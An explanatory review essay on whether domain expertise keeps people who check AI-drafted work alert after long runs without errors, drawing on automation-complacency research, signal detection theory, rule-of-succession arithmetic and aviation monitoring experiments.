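# Does expertise keep people who check AI alert after a long run without errors?

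## What does it mean for an overseer's trust to drift?

Hospitals, software companies and schools now let AI systems draft many pieces of work and ask a person, the overseer, to notice and correct the errors. This protects people only while the overseer keeps checking, and research on automation, much of it older than today's AI, suggests that people check a machine less once it has worked well for a long time. One common response is to choose overseers who know the subject well, but how much that helps is less clear than it seems.

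Suppose a radiologist with fifteen years of practice has approved four hundred chest X-ray reports drafted by an AI and found nothing wrong. The next draft describes the lungs as clear, but the image shows a small nodule behind the collarbone. Her training probably makes her more likely than a first-year trainee to catch the mistake. But whether her expertise has kept her alert depends on whether she is as likely to catch it now as she was in her first week with the AI.

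Her four hundred drafts form a clean run, a series of outputs in which the overseer has noticed no error. If she missed two nodules in March, the run still looks clean to her. Some errors are silent, meaning they give no outward sign, like faulty code that passes its tests. When an overseer misses a silent error, she counts that output as part of the clean run, even though the error should have ended it.

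### Trust, reliance and drift

Trust is the overseer's belief that the next output will be right. Reliance is her behaviour, such as signing an AI-drafted report without opening the image. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as an observable behaviour. They note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. For example, a radiologist with sixty drafts to clear before noon can sign them without checking the images even if she thinks the AI is mediocre.

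Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its user to understand completely. How closely trust and reliance are connected depends on how researchers measure the connection. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations across people and found that they were quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a stronger connection. It asked users to rate their trust after each exchange with an AI, grouped the exchanges by the latest rating, and found that users accepted wrong advice most often at ratings of 9 and 10. Rejection of correct advice fell steeply as trust rose, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90.

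These results conflict less than they appear to. Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than correlations between individuals, because averaging removes the scatter. Each person may also rely more as their own trust grows, even if the trusting people in a sample rely no more than the sceptics. In either case, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what an overseer does.

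Drift is a fall in checking that goes further than the evidence of reliability justifies. Suppose the radiologist used to read every image in full and now glances at one in five. Part of that reduction may be sensible, depending on the optimal rate of checking for a machine with that record, and only the excess is drift. Complacency is monitoring a machine less often or less closely than its error rate calls for, and people can be complacent whether or not they used to check more. A trainee who has never opened the images is complacent from the first day but hasn't drifted.

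Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. The radiologist makes the first kind of error if she signs off on a fracture in the draft that the image does not show, and the second if she misses the nodule because it is not in the draft.

An overseer can make either kind of error without trusting the tool. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on their own studies of breast screening, in which specialists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them on others. The harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. When cancers were hard to detect,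 the researchers found signs that readers relied on the software more than they normally would, even without believing it was reliable.

Drift is hard to establish in real work, as *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. A stricter comparison, between the first and second half of each person's reviews, gave a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Written comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become lenient. The AI's changes had not become smaller either.

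Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They reason that reviewers whose trust had merely become more accurate would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. This inference is weak, because someone with good grounds for trust also has good grounds for inspecting less, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Developers updated the AI agents during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Their figures could therefore reflect either drift or a reasonable response to better agents.

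### Why an overseer misses a late error

When the radiologist misses the nodule after four hundred good drafts, the miss could have at least three causes. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which a person watching for rare signals detects fewer of them, or responds more slowly, as the watch goes on. The second is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This can happen well before anyone is tired. The third is too much trust in the AI, because the clean run has led her to believe that it gets chest X-rays right.

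In ordinary work, fatigue, drifting trust and rare errors occur together, so people confuse them, but they have different causes. A night's sleep relieves a radiologist's fatigue without changing her opinion of the AI. News that the same AI has failed at another hospital changes her opinion, but not how tired she is or how rarely she sees errors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers some evidence that belief in an AI's reliability affects vigilance separately from fatigue. In this study of people working with AI agents, participants detected silent defects more often when the defect came directly after a visible failure. The advantage shrank if a correct interaction came in between. One good output is too little time for fatigue to build up, so a quick return of confidence is the more likely explanation. However, one participant recalled checking harder after an early failure because they suspected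 a trap in the questions, so the effect may differ in routine work such as radiology, where there is no experimenter to suspect.

### Two kinds of experience

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of the output, here radiology. Tool experience is time spent working with a particular AI or machine. The radiologist had fifteen years of domain expertise and no tool experience when the hospital installed the software. A trainee who has since reviewed two thousand drafts has more tool experience than she does.

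Overseers need domain expertise. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that people who supervise automation cannot be unskilled, because they would not know what they were looking at or for. But expertise helps only if overseers check the AI's work. For example, a radiologist who knows what a nodule looks like still has to open the image to find one.

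Experience with a tool can make people more or less alert to its errors. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that users may learn to trust a tool highly for some kinds of case and only a little for others, which would direct their attention to where it is needed. But each draft in which the radiologist sees nothing wrong adds to her clean run as well as to her tool experience. Among the code reviewers, approval rose with this kind of experience, which was measured by the number of reviews of AI-written code they had done, not by how well they could program.

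### Catch rate, sensitivity and criterion

The catch rate is the share of errors that the overseer detects. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she flags, since anyone can catch every error by flagging everything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the radiologist flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Her catch rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%.

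Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for tasks of this kind, separates two reasons why a catch rate can fall. Sensitivity is how well a person tells good outputs from bad. The criterion is how much suspicion she needs before she raises an alarm. In the simplest version of the theory, the suspicion that correct drafts arouse and the suspicion that wrong drafts arouse follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them:

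d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into the matching score on a standard bell curve, so that 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher c means more reluctance to raise an alarm. Some invented figures for the radiologist show how the two can change:

| What has happened | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
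|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first week with the AI | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| She has become less willing to flag a draft | 53% | 2% | 2.12 | 0.99 |
| She tells good drafts from bad less well | 53% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| She skips half the drafts and reads the rest as before | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

The overseers in the second and third rows have the same catch rate for different reasons. One sees problems as well as she ever did but has stopped speaking up about doubtful cases, while the other is confused. Readers can't tell the two apart if a study reports only the share of errors caught.

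The last row shows a limit of the method. If a radiologist skips half the drafts, the formulas give her a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though she is no less skilled. To find out what happened, a researcher also needs a record of which images she opened.

Alberdi and colleagues describe changes of both sorts in screening. When the software has marked nothing, a reader may require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman for tests, which is close to a shift in criterion. The reader may also search the unmarked parts of the image less thoroughly. They argue that both can be reasonable responses to a sensitive tool, because a screening programme can recall only so many women and an unmarked area is usually healthy. The reader may then catch more cancers overall with the software and still miss some that she would have found without it.

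### A higher start or a slower fall

Experts can have an advantage over novices in two places: the catch rate at which they begin and the speed at which it falls. Consider these invented results:

- Expert: catches 90% of errors at the start and 60% after 400 clean outputs.
- Novice: catches 60% of errors at the start and 30% after 400 clean outputs.

The expert catches more errors than the novice throughout, and a hospital would be right to prefer her. Even so, her expertise has not slowed the decline, since both lost 30 percentage points. It would have slowed the decline if she had gone from 90% to 85%. The comparison also depends on the scale, so anyone who claims that experts decline "more slowly" has to state which one they are using. The expert lost a third of her initial catch rate and the novice lost half, but the expert's misses quadrupled, from 10% to 40%, while the novice's less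 than doubled, from 40% to 70%.

A researcher can measure the starting advantage by giving experts and novices with equal tool experience the same errors early on and comparing the results. To measure the fall, the researcher must also vary the number of correct outputs before the error, say 5 for some participants and 400 for others, and test whether the longer run reduces error detection less among experts than among novices. The errors must be equally hard to detect at both positions. Each participant provides only one such observation, because noticing the first error ends the clean run. A study therefore needs many experts for many hours, which is expensive.

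Researchers need further comparisons to separate the causes. Adding breaks or spreading the run over several days reduces the effect of fatigue. It is harder to separate the effect of believing the AI is reliable from the effect of errors being rare, because a long run without errors usually occurs when errors are rare. One option is to keep the outputs identical and vary what participants know about the AI's past record.

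Few studies have this form. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In an older and much broader review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in both novices and experts, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is evidence against experts being immune, but it does not show whether they are affected as much as novices, or as quickly.

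### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some safety researchers object to the vocabulary itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency caused by automation as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that no observation can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, if an investigator concludes that the radiologist missed the nodule because she was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the miss, the investigator has explained nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

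In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied by defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance, so evidence could prove claims about them false. This is a good answer for trust, because an overseer's trust can be high on a day when she makes no mistakes, and an experiment can show that her trust failed to predict her checking. But the three concepts do not include complacency, the critics' main example.

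The label "complacency" also blames the expert. Alberdi and colleagues call it a value judgement and cite the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that the trouble often lies in the design of the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who proposed that operators often know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks. *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) gives the example of a workplace poster urging employees to "overcome complacency", whereas a specialist would look at the design of the task.

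The objection holds when people judge an overseer complacent after an accident. It is much weaker when researchers measure checking separately from the miss and compare it with a standard set in advance. The hospital's software can log whether the radiologist opened the image. Whether she should have opened it after four hundred good drafts depends on how likely the next one was to be wrong and how much harm a missed nodule would do.

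## When does a clean record justify less checking, and what can expertise add?

Probability theory offers a first estimate of how likely the radiologist's next draft is to be wrong. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a person should expect of a repeated trial if she knows nothing about it except the results so far. For an AI that has produced n correct outputs and no wrong ones, his rule of succession gives:

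expected error rate = 1 / (n + 2)

After 400 good drafts, the expected error rate is 1 in 402, or about 0.25%. After ten, it would be 1 in 12, or more than 8%. The rule starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before the first draft she considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary drafts to the record, one right and one wrong, so the estimate shrinks as the run grows but never reaches zero.

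A hospital may also want to know how high the AI's error rate could be and still produce such a run by luck. If the AI gets a share p of drafts wrong and its errors are independent, the chance of n correct drafts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. For 400 drafts it gives 0.75%, three times Laplace's estimate.

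Some relaxation is therefore rational. If the radiologist still spent as long on each draft as she did in her first week, she would be ignoring good evidence and taking time from other patients. A short run without errors justifies much less relaxation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a 2015 near miss on the railway at Bessacarr in Doncaster, England. Track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were running, and they assumed that the same walk would be safe after lunch. By Laplace's rule, one uneventful walk, with no other evidence, gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 3.

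### Clean runs with imperfect reviewers

Both formulas assume that someone would have noticed every error. Vets who want to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection can't assume this, because their tests miss some infected animals and they test only a sample. Certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. Instead, according to a review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), epidemiologists choose a low level of infection and calculate how likely the survey was to find nothing if the infection were present at that level.

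The same reasoning works for an overseer. Let q be the share of outputs she reads, and d the share of errors she recognises in the outputs she reads. An output then leads to a noticed error with probability p × q × d. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* multiplies prevalence by test sensitivity in the same way, though its full formula also has a term for false positives. An overseer can leave that term out if someone looks into every draft she flags, since a false alarm then comes to light. The upper bound on the error rate becomes:

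upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × q × d)

Here are some invented figures for reviewers who have each seen 300 outputs and noticed nothing wrong:

| Reviewer | Share read (q) | Errors recognised when read (d) | Catch rate (q × d) | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who reads everything | 100% | 80% | 80% | 1.25% |
| Novice who reads everything | 100% | 30% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Expert who reads one in five | 20% | 80% | 16% | 6.25% |

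The expert who reads one output in five catches about half as many errors as the novice who reads them all, so her clean record is weaker evidence than his. To match his catch rate, she would have to read at least 37.5% of the outputs. Her 300 outputs are equivalent to only 48 perfect checks. If she counts all 300 as verified, she will put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%, less than a sixth of the correct figure. Drift can begin this way, when she notices fewer errors because she reads less and takes that as further proof that the AI is good.

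If the AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong, 300 outputs contain six errors on average. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* multiplies sample size, prevalence and sensitivity to get the expected number of true positives. By that method, the expert who reads everything should notice 4.8 errors, the novice 1.8 and the expert who samples about one. The chance of noticing none is below 1% for the expert who reads everything, 16% for the novice and 38% for the expert who samples, whose clean record would then contain about five wrong outputs.

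### When checking stops paying

How far an overseer should relax also depends on what checks and errors cost. Suppose a check takes $5 of a reviewer's time and a missed error costs $2,000. A check prevents that loss only if the output is wrong (probability p) and the reviewer recognises the error (probability d), so on average it saves p × d × $2,000. For an expert with d = 0.8, checking saves more than it costs when the expected error rate, p, is above about 0.31%.

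If the radiologist has read every output, the error rate she should expect after a long clean run is roughly 1 / (n × d), where n is the number of outputs and d is her chance of catching an error. After about 400 outputs, the number she has read so far, the rate falls to 0.31%. If a check costs $5 and a missed nodule costs $2,000, that is the point at which reading the next output stops being worth her time. But a missed nodule can cost far more. At $200,000, she would need about 40,000 clean outputs to reach that point.

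Recognising more errors does not change this number. For a novice with d = 0.3, checking also stops being worth its cost after about 400 fully read outputs. His clean run is weaker evidence, but his checks are also worth less, and the two effects cancel. If we apply Laplace's rule only to noticed errors, the chance that the next check finds one after n clean outputs is 1 / (n + 2) for both novice and expert. Checking is therefore worth its cost until n is close to the cost of an error divided by the cost of a check. An expert's time usually costs more, so unless she reads much faster, she has reason to relax sooner than a novice. If her check cost $20, it would stop being worth it after 100 clean outputs.

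A cautious hospital would use the upper bound instead of the expected rate, and would wait for about 1,200 clean outputs instead of 400. The overseer should still read some outputs after passing the threshold, because otherwise she couldn't tell if the AI had become worse. Meletis and colleagues describe the same balance in animal disease, where a programme's total cost is the cost of surveillance plus the expected cost of the infections it misses.

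In 2000, Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki based their account of complacency on a trade-off of this kind. They argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than the optimal rate. An operator with several instruments has to leave each one unwatched some of the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, and Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming the operator for it.

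Their argument requires researchers to work out the best rate of checking first and then record where people look, for instance with the eye-tracking that later experiments used on air traffic controllers. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best rate for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. When the researchers applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient. These results depend on the penalty the model assigns to each glance. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, while in the dollar calculation above it changes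 with reliability.

An overseer's catch rate can also fall while the overall result improves. Suppose an alarm misses 10% of faults and its operator catches half of those, so 5% get past both. A better alarm misses only 1%, and the operator, now relaxed, catches a fifth of those, so 0.8% get past both.

*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes Wickens and Dixon's pooled analysis of 22 studies. People and machines together detected more critical events as the machine's reliability rose, even though the people themselves may have missed more of them. When reliability was below about 70%, the combination did worse than people working without automation.

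In their own experiment, 65 engineering students watched simulated engine gauges. Most had an alarm that caught between 69% and 94% of the failures. Every group with an alarm did better than the group without one, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. The students with the least reliable alarm needed extra attention to gain their advantage, and they did worse on another task. None of the students had used the simulation before, so the experiment does not show how specialists would have divided their attention.

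### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These formulas assume that the AI stays the same, but developers often change it. Suppose the vendor updates the AI, and the radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version gets 5% of drafts wrong. That possibility alone adds 0.5 percentage points to her expected error rate, which is enough to make checking worthwhile again at the original prices. Her 400 good drafts are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

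New kinds of task cause the same difficulty. Four hundred correct reports on adults are weak evidence of the AI's accuracy on infants, whose chests look different. Yet Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *The Belief Update Gate* that a user who has seen an AI perform well may carry high expectations into a substantially different task.

Errors also come in clusters. An AI that misreads one X-ray of a severely curved spine will probably misread the next one too. Suppose 300 drafts cover 30 kinds of case, ten of each, and the AI gets each kind either always right or always wrong. The radiologist then has 30 separate pieces of evidence instead of 300, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 10% instead of 1%. Clustering is usually weaker than that. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the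 correlation within it. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 drafts count as about 107 independent drafts, and the bound is 2.8%.

The most serious problem is that overseers count missed errors as successes. The formula with q and d corrects for this only if the overseer knows both numbers. A log of opened images gives her q, but she can't learn d from her own work because she doesn't know how many errors she missed. An average value of d can also mislead her. If she recognises 95% of wrongly reported fractures but only 20% of missed nodules, then 300 clean drafts, even if she read them all, are still consistent with the AI missing a nodule in 5% of them. If she can't recognise a type of error at all, d is zero for that type, and a clean run of any length is no evidence that such errors are absent.

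People may revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy less than Laplace's rule requires. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers to questions about grammar, travel planning and images. After each of the ten questions in a task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these estimates with a more general version of Laplace's rule, in which a person's starting opinion counts as some number of imaginary outputs. On average, people revised their estimates about half as much as this rule required. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same number as before, although some may have changed their opinion slightly and rounded to the same number.

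This finding counts against the idea that people always learn too much from a few successes. But participants found out about every error, including the ones they would have missed, and overseers at work do not. A person can update cautiously on each result and still become overconfident if many of the apparent successes are errors they missed.

### How expertise could protect an overseer

The simplest argument for expertise is that experts recognise more errors. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a commentary on everyday AI use, that this limits automation bias among specialists. A doctor can usually see when a recommendation makes no clinical sense, and a pilot can compare one instrument with another. A layperson may not know what a good answer looks like and may never discover the error.

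Experts also see shorter runs without errors because they recognize more of the errors they read. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an expert who reads everything notices an error about once in every 63 outputs, and each one reminds her that checking is needed. The novice notices one in about 167, so he has longer to grow confident between errors. Recognizing more errors could therefore slow the decline in an expert's checking as well as raise its starting level, but this effect weakens as AI improves. If one output in a thousand is wrong, even an expert who reads everything goes 1,250 outputs, on average, between the errors she notices.

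Experts may also get better feedback later. A radiologist who hears that a patient's biopsy found cancer can check the X-ray again to see whether the draft should have mentioned it, whereas someone without her training would not know which draft to doubt.

Expertise might also help an overseer decide what to read. Meletis and colleagues describe risk-based sampling, in which vets test the animals most likely to be infected. Suppose the radiologist can pick out the fifth of drafts that contains half of the errors. If she reads only those, she catches 40% of all errors, more than the novice who reads everything. This depends on her knowing where the AI goes wrong, and the cases that are hard for an AI may not be the ones that are hard for radiologists.

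Expertise may also help because people tend to hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than themselves, and an expert has better grounds for trusting herself. She may also be sceptical from the start. Suppose her experience of medical software leaves her as wary as if she had already seen three errors in ten outputs. In the earlier example, with a $5 check and a $2,000 error, she would need about 1,200 clean outputs instead of 400 before checking was no longer worth the cost. A long enough clean run would still outweigh her scepticism.

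Some evidence suggests that experts give less weight than laypeople to a machine's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore compared laypeople with national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on advice from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They discounted good advice, so their scepticism doesn't show skill at spotting bad advice. The experiment did not track how people's reliance on the algorithm changed over a long series of correct answers.

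### Why expertise might not protect

All of these advantages except scepticism and confidence depend on the expert examining the output or hearing about the error later. Stein himself describes specialists who still had their knowledge but had stopped using it to question a system by the time it failed.

Experts are also busy, and a good tool can add to their work. Alberdi and colleagues point out that designers who make a warning system more sensitive usually make it raise more false alarms too. Radiologists want to work out why the software marked each spot, which takes time they could have used to search the rest of the image.

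Workload can also weaken the link between scepticism and behaviour. In a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of aviators, stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but they followed its advice more when their mental workload was higher.

Stein argues that people outside their own field judge an answer by its polish because they have no better evidence. A hurried expert may similarly sign a draft because it names the right structures, gives plausible measurements and uses the phrases her colleagues use. An AI can get all of this right and still miss a nodule. If skimming lowers d from 0.8 to 0.3, she catches no more errors than the novice does by reading carefully.

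Experience may even make people more likely to relax. In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener listed experience, training and knowledge among the causes of complacency, although all three are supposed to prevent accidents. Aerossurance pairs his remark with the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's explanation that experience makes operators better at dealing with problems, which can make a situation feel less risky and lead them to accept more risk. The evidence for these arguments comes mainly from accident reports, whose investigators knew the outcome before they looked for complacency. Years of relying on an AI might also erode the expert's skill, so that d falls along with q.

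### Experts and novices judge an insect classifier

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether people who know a subject adjust their trust differently from people who don't. The researchers chose entomology because a layperson can tell a tarantula from a grasshopper, but many other identifications require training. They analysed results from 111 of the 116 people they recruited. The experienced participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and some worked in the field. The novices were students, mostly in computing, who knew little or nothing about insects.

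Each participant reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods in an online session of about 20 minutes. They saw a label beside each photograph, supposedly from an AI, and a copy of the image highlighting the parts the label was based on. An entomologist had actually written the labels and made the highlights. Nineteen labels were correct and 21 were wrong. Half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their confidence in each label, and after every five photographs they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

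The order of correct and incorrect labels strongly affected experienced participants' trust. Those who saw the correct labels first began with fairly high trust and lost it when the errors appeared. In written comments at the end, 21 of these 28 people said their trust had fallen. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which mostly stayed low even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, and 11 said they had not trusted the system at all. One wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response."

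Novices trusted the system whichever order they saw, and they significantly overestimated its accuracy, most likely because they could not tell which labels were wrong. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might have behaved like the experienced participants if they had been able to judge the errors. On this reading, experienced people respond differently because they can see errors that novices miss, not because they are more watchful by temperament.

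The participants who saw the correct labels first were in the situation most like the radiologist's, and their results are encouraging. After 19 correct labels, people who knew about insects still noticed when the system went wrong and trusted it less. But 19 labels make a short clean run, and 21 errors in a row followed, which are much easier to notice than a single bad draft after 400 good ones. The researchers also reported trust and estimates of accuracy, not the share of wrong labels each group caught.

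The procedure also limits the result, because participants had to rate every label before they could see the next one. They could not approve an output without looking at it, as a busy overseer does. This fixed q in the formula at 100%, so the experiment could not show whether a clean run leads experienced people to inspect less, or whether they would keep inspecting for longer than novices.

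## What happens when reliable automation fails, and do trained operators notice?

Aviation psychologists have long studied people who supervise automation and are free to stop checking it. In their simulations, a person flies an aircraft by hand while a computer monitors some of the instruments and occasionally misses a fault. Most participants had no flight training, but some experiments used pilots or air traffic controllers.

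### An automated engine monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported an experiment that became a model for many later ones. Each participant had three tasks on one screen. She used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. A computer did the third task for her, which was to monitor four temperature and pressure gauges.

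*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. When the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the fault and press a key before the fault went away by itself. Participants who missed a fault got no sign of it, so they could go on thinking that the computer was working well.

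The 24 participants knew that the computer would miss some faults and that they had to catch those themselves. But the researchers also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for others it caught 9 in every block. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels.

People whose computer had constant reliability detected 33% of the faults it missed, while people whose computer had varying reliability detected 82%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in all eleven later blocks.

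The difference depended on whether the computer's reliability stayed the same. Neither computer had a clean record, so the result does not show that a clean record makes people careless. Even the better one missed two faults every ten minutes. The worse one missed seven, but people using it did not catch a significantly different share of the faults it missed, so the rarity of errors does not explain the result. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way.

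The effect was large enough to matter for safety. Averaged over the participants, the computer caught the same share of faults in both conditions, about 72%. At the detection rates above, person and computer together would catch about 81% of all faults when the computer's reliability was constant and about 95% when it varied.

Moray and Inagaki's objection, that an operator with several tasks must leave each one unwatched some of the time, applies here because the researchers did not work out how often participants should have looked at the gauges. If the participants whose automation had constant reliability had sensibly moved their attention to flying and fuel, they should have done better at those tasks than the other group, but they did not. This is fairly good evidence that they gained nothing by neglecting the gauges, though both tasks may have been too coarse a measure to show a small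 gain.

The researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, so participants had to find every fault themselves. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved but still found fewer faults than the others.

In a second experiment, the participants' only task was to watch the gauges, and they detected nearly all of the computer's failures, whether its reliability was constant or not. This may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found no reliable evidence of complacency in 1989, since their participants had nothing to do besides a simulated air traffic control task, which they performed with and without a computer's help.

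### One failure after a long run

An engine monitor that fails every few minutes is a poor model of the AI a radiologist checks. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used a closer one, in which the automation failed only once, either early or late in the session. When people had other tasks to perform, fewer detected a late failure than an early one.

This is one of the few results about the fall in the catch rate, not just its level. But operators have also done more work by the time a late failure occurs, so tiredness could produce the same difference.

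Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, replicated the finding in two studies, one of which included a single failure over three sessions. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. They monitored badly when the systems were as reliable as real ones, and they got worse as they gained experience. Tiredness is a less likely explanation for a decline over several sessions, because people can rest between them, so experience with the system seems to have made participants less alert.

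Demanding displays made monitoring worse. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, seems to describe the same two studies. It also reports that performance on the more demanding tasks kept getting worse with experience. People who reported more trust in automation, and who used it more often, also monitored less well. A radiologist's task is more demanding than reading a gauge, which is a reason for concern about long runs without errors in her work. But an X-ray is demanding for a novice partly because he doesn't know what to look for, and her training removes some of that difficulty.

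Neither experiment compared specialists with novices, and neither used an AI that drafts text or reads images. A study design published in May 2026 would test how streaks of correct AI output affect 200 people who check for phishing emails, but it has no results yet.

### What came before the failure

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) separately varied the length of the run and the person's earlier experience of failure. In their Berlin study, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. Before accepting, students could click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs to check the diagnosis.

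*Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, reports that the students practiced for about four hours on the first day and had to pass a test on the second. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check its diagnosis. The students were novices in spaceflight, but they had learned to find these faults without help.

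At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students had seen five correct diagnoses just before it, and half had seen twenty. In each half, some students had also met a wrong diagnosis at the very beginning. The numbers who followed the wrong advice at the end were:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
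| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Seeing the aid fail earlier clearly helped students reject its wrong advice. Only 4.5% of the students who had seen it fail followed the wrong advice, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. The length of the run made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer followed the wrong advice after twenty correct diagnoses than after five.

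This is weak evidence against a rapid decline. With 22 students in each group, the figures are compatible with the longer run having lowered the error rate by more than 30 percentage points or raised it by about ten. Twenty correct diagnoses is also a short run. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next diagnosis would be wrong was still 1 in 22, so it was sensible for students to keep checking.

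Students whose aid failed at the start trusted it much less afterwards, and needed about twenty correct diagnoses to regain their original level of trust. But their checking did not fall as their trust recovered. Throughout the session they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had not experienced an early failure.

In another experiment in the same paper, 42 of 56 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. Over time they stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, but on average they still looked at more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in efficiency. This fall in checking is not drift, because it saved effort without lowering the quality of the diagnosis. The exception was the most complicated faults, where a full check included operating the controls and watching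 the effect. Students with the most highly automated aid often skipped that step.

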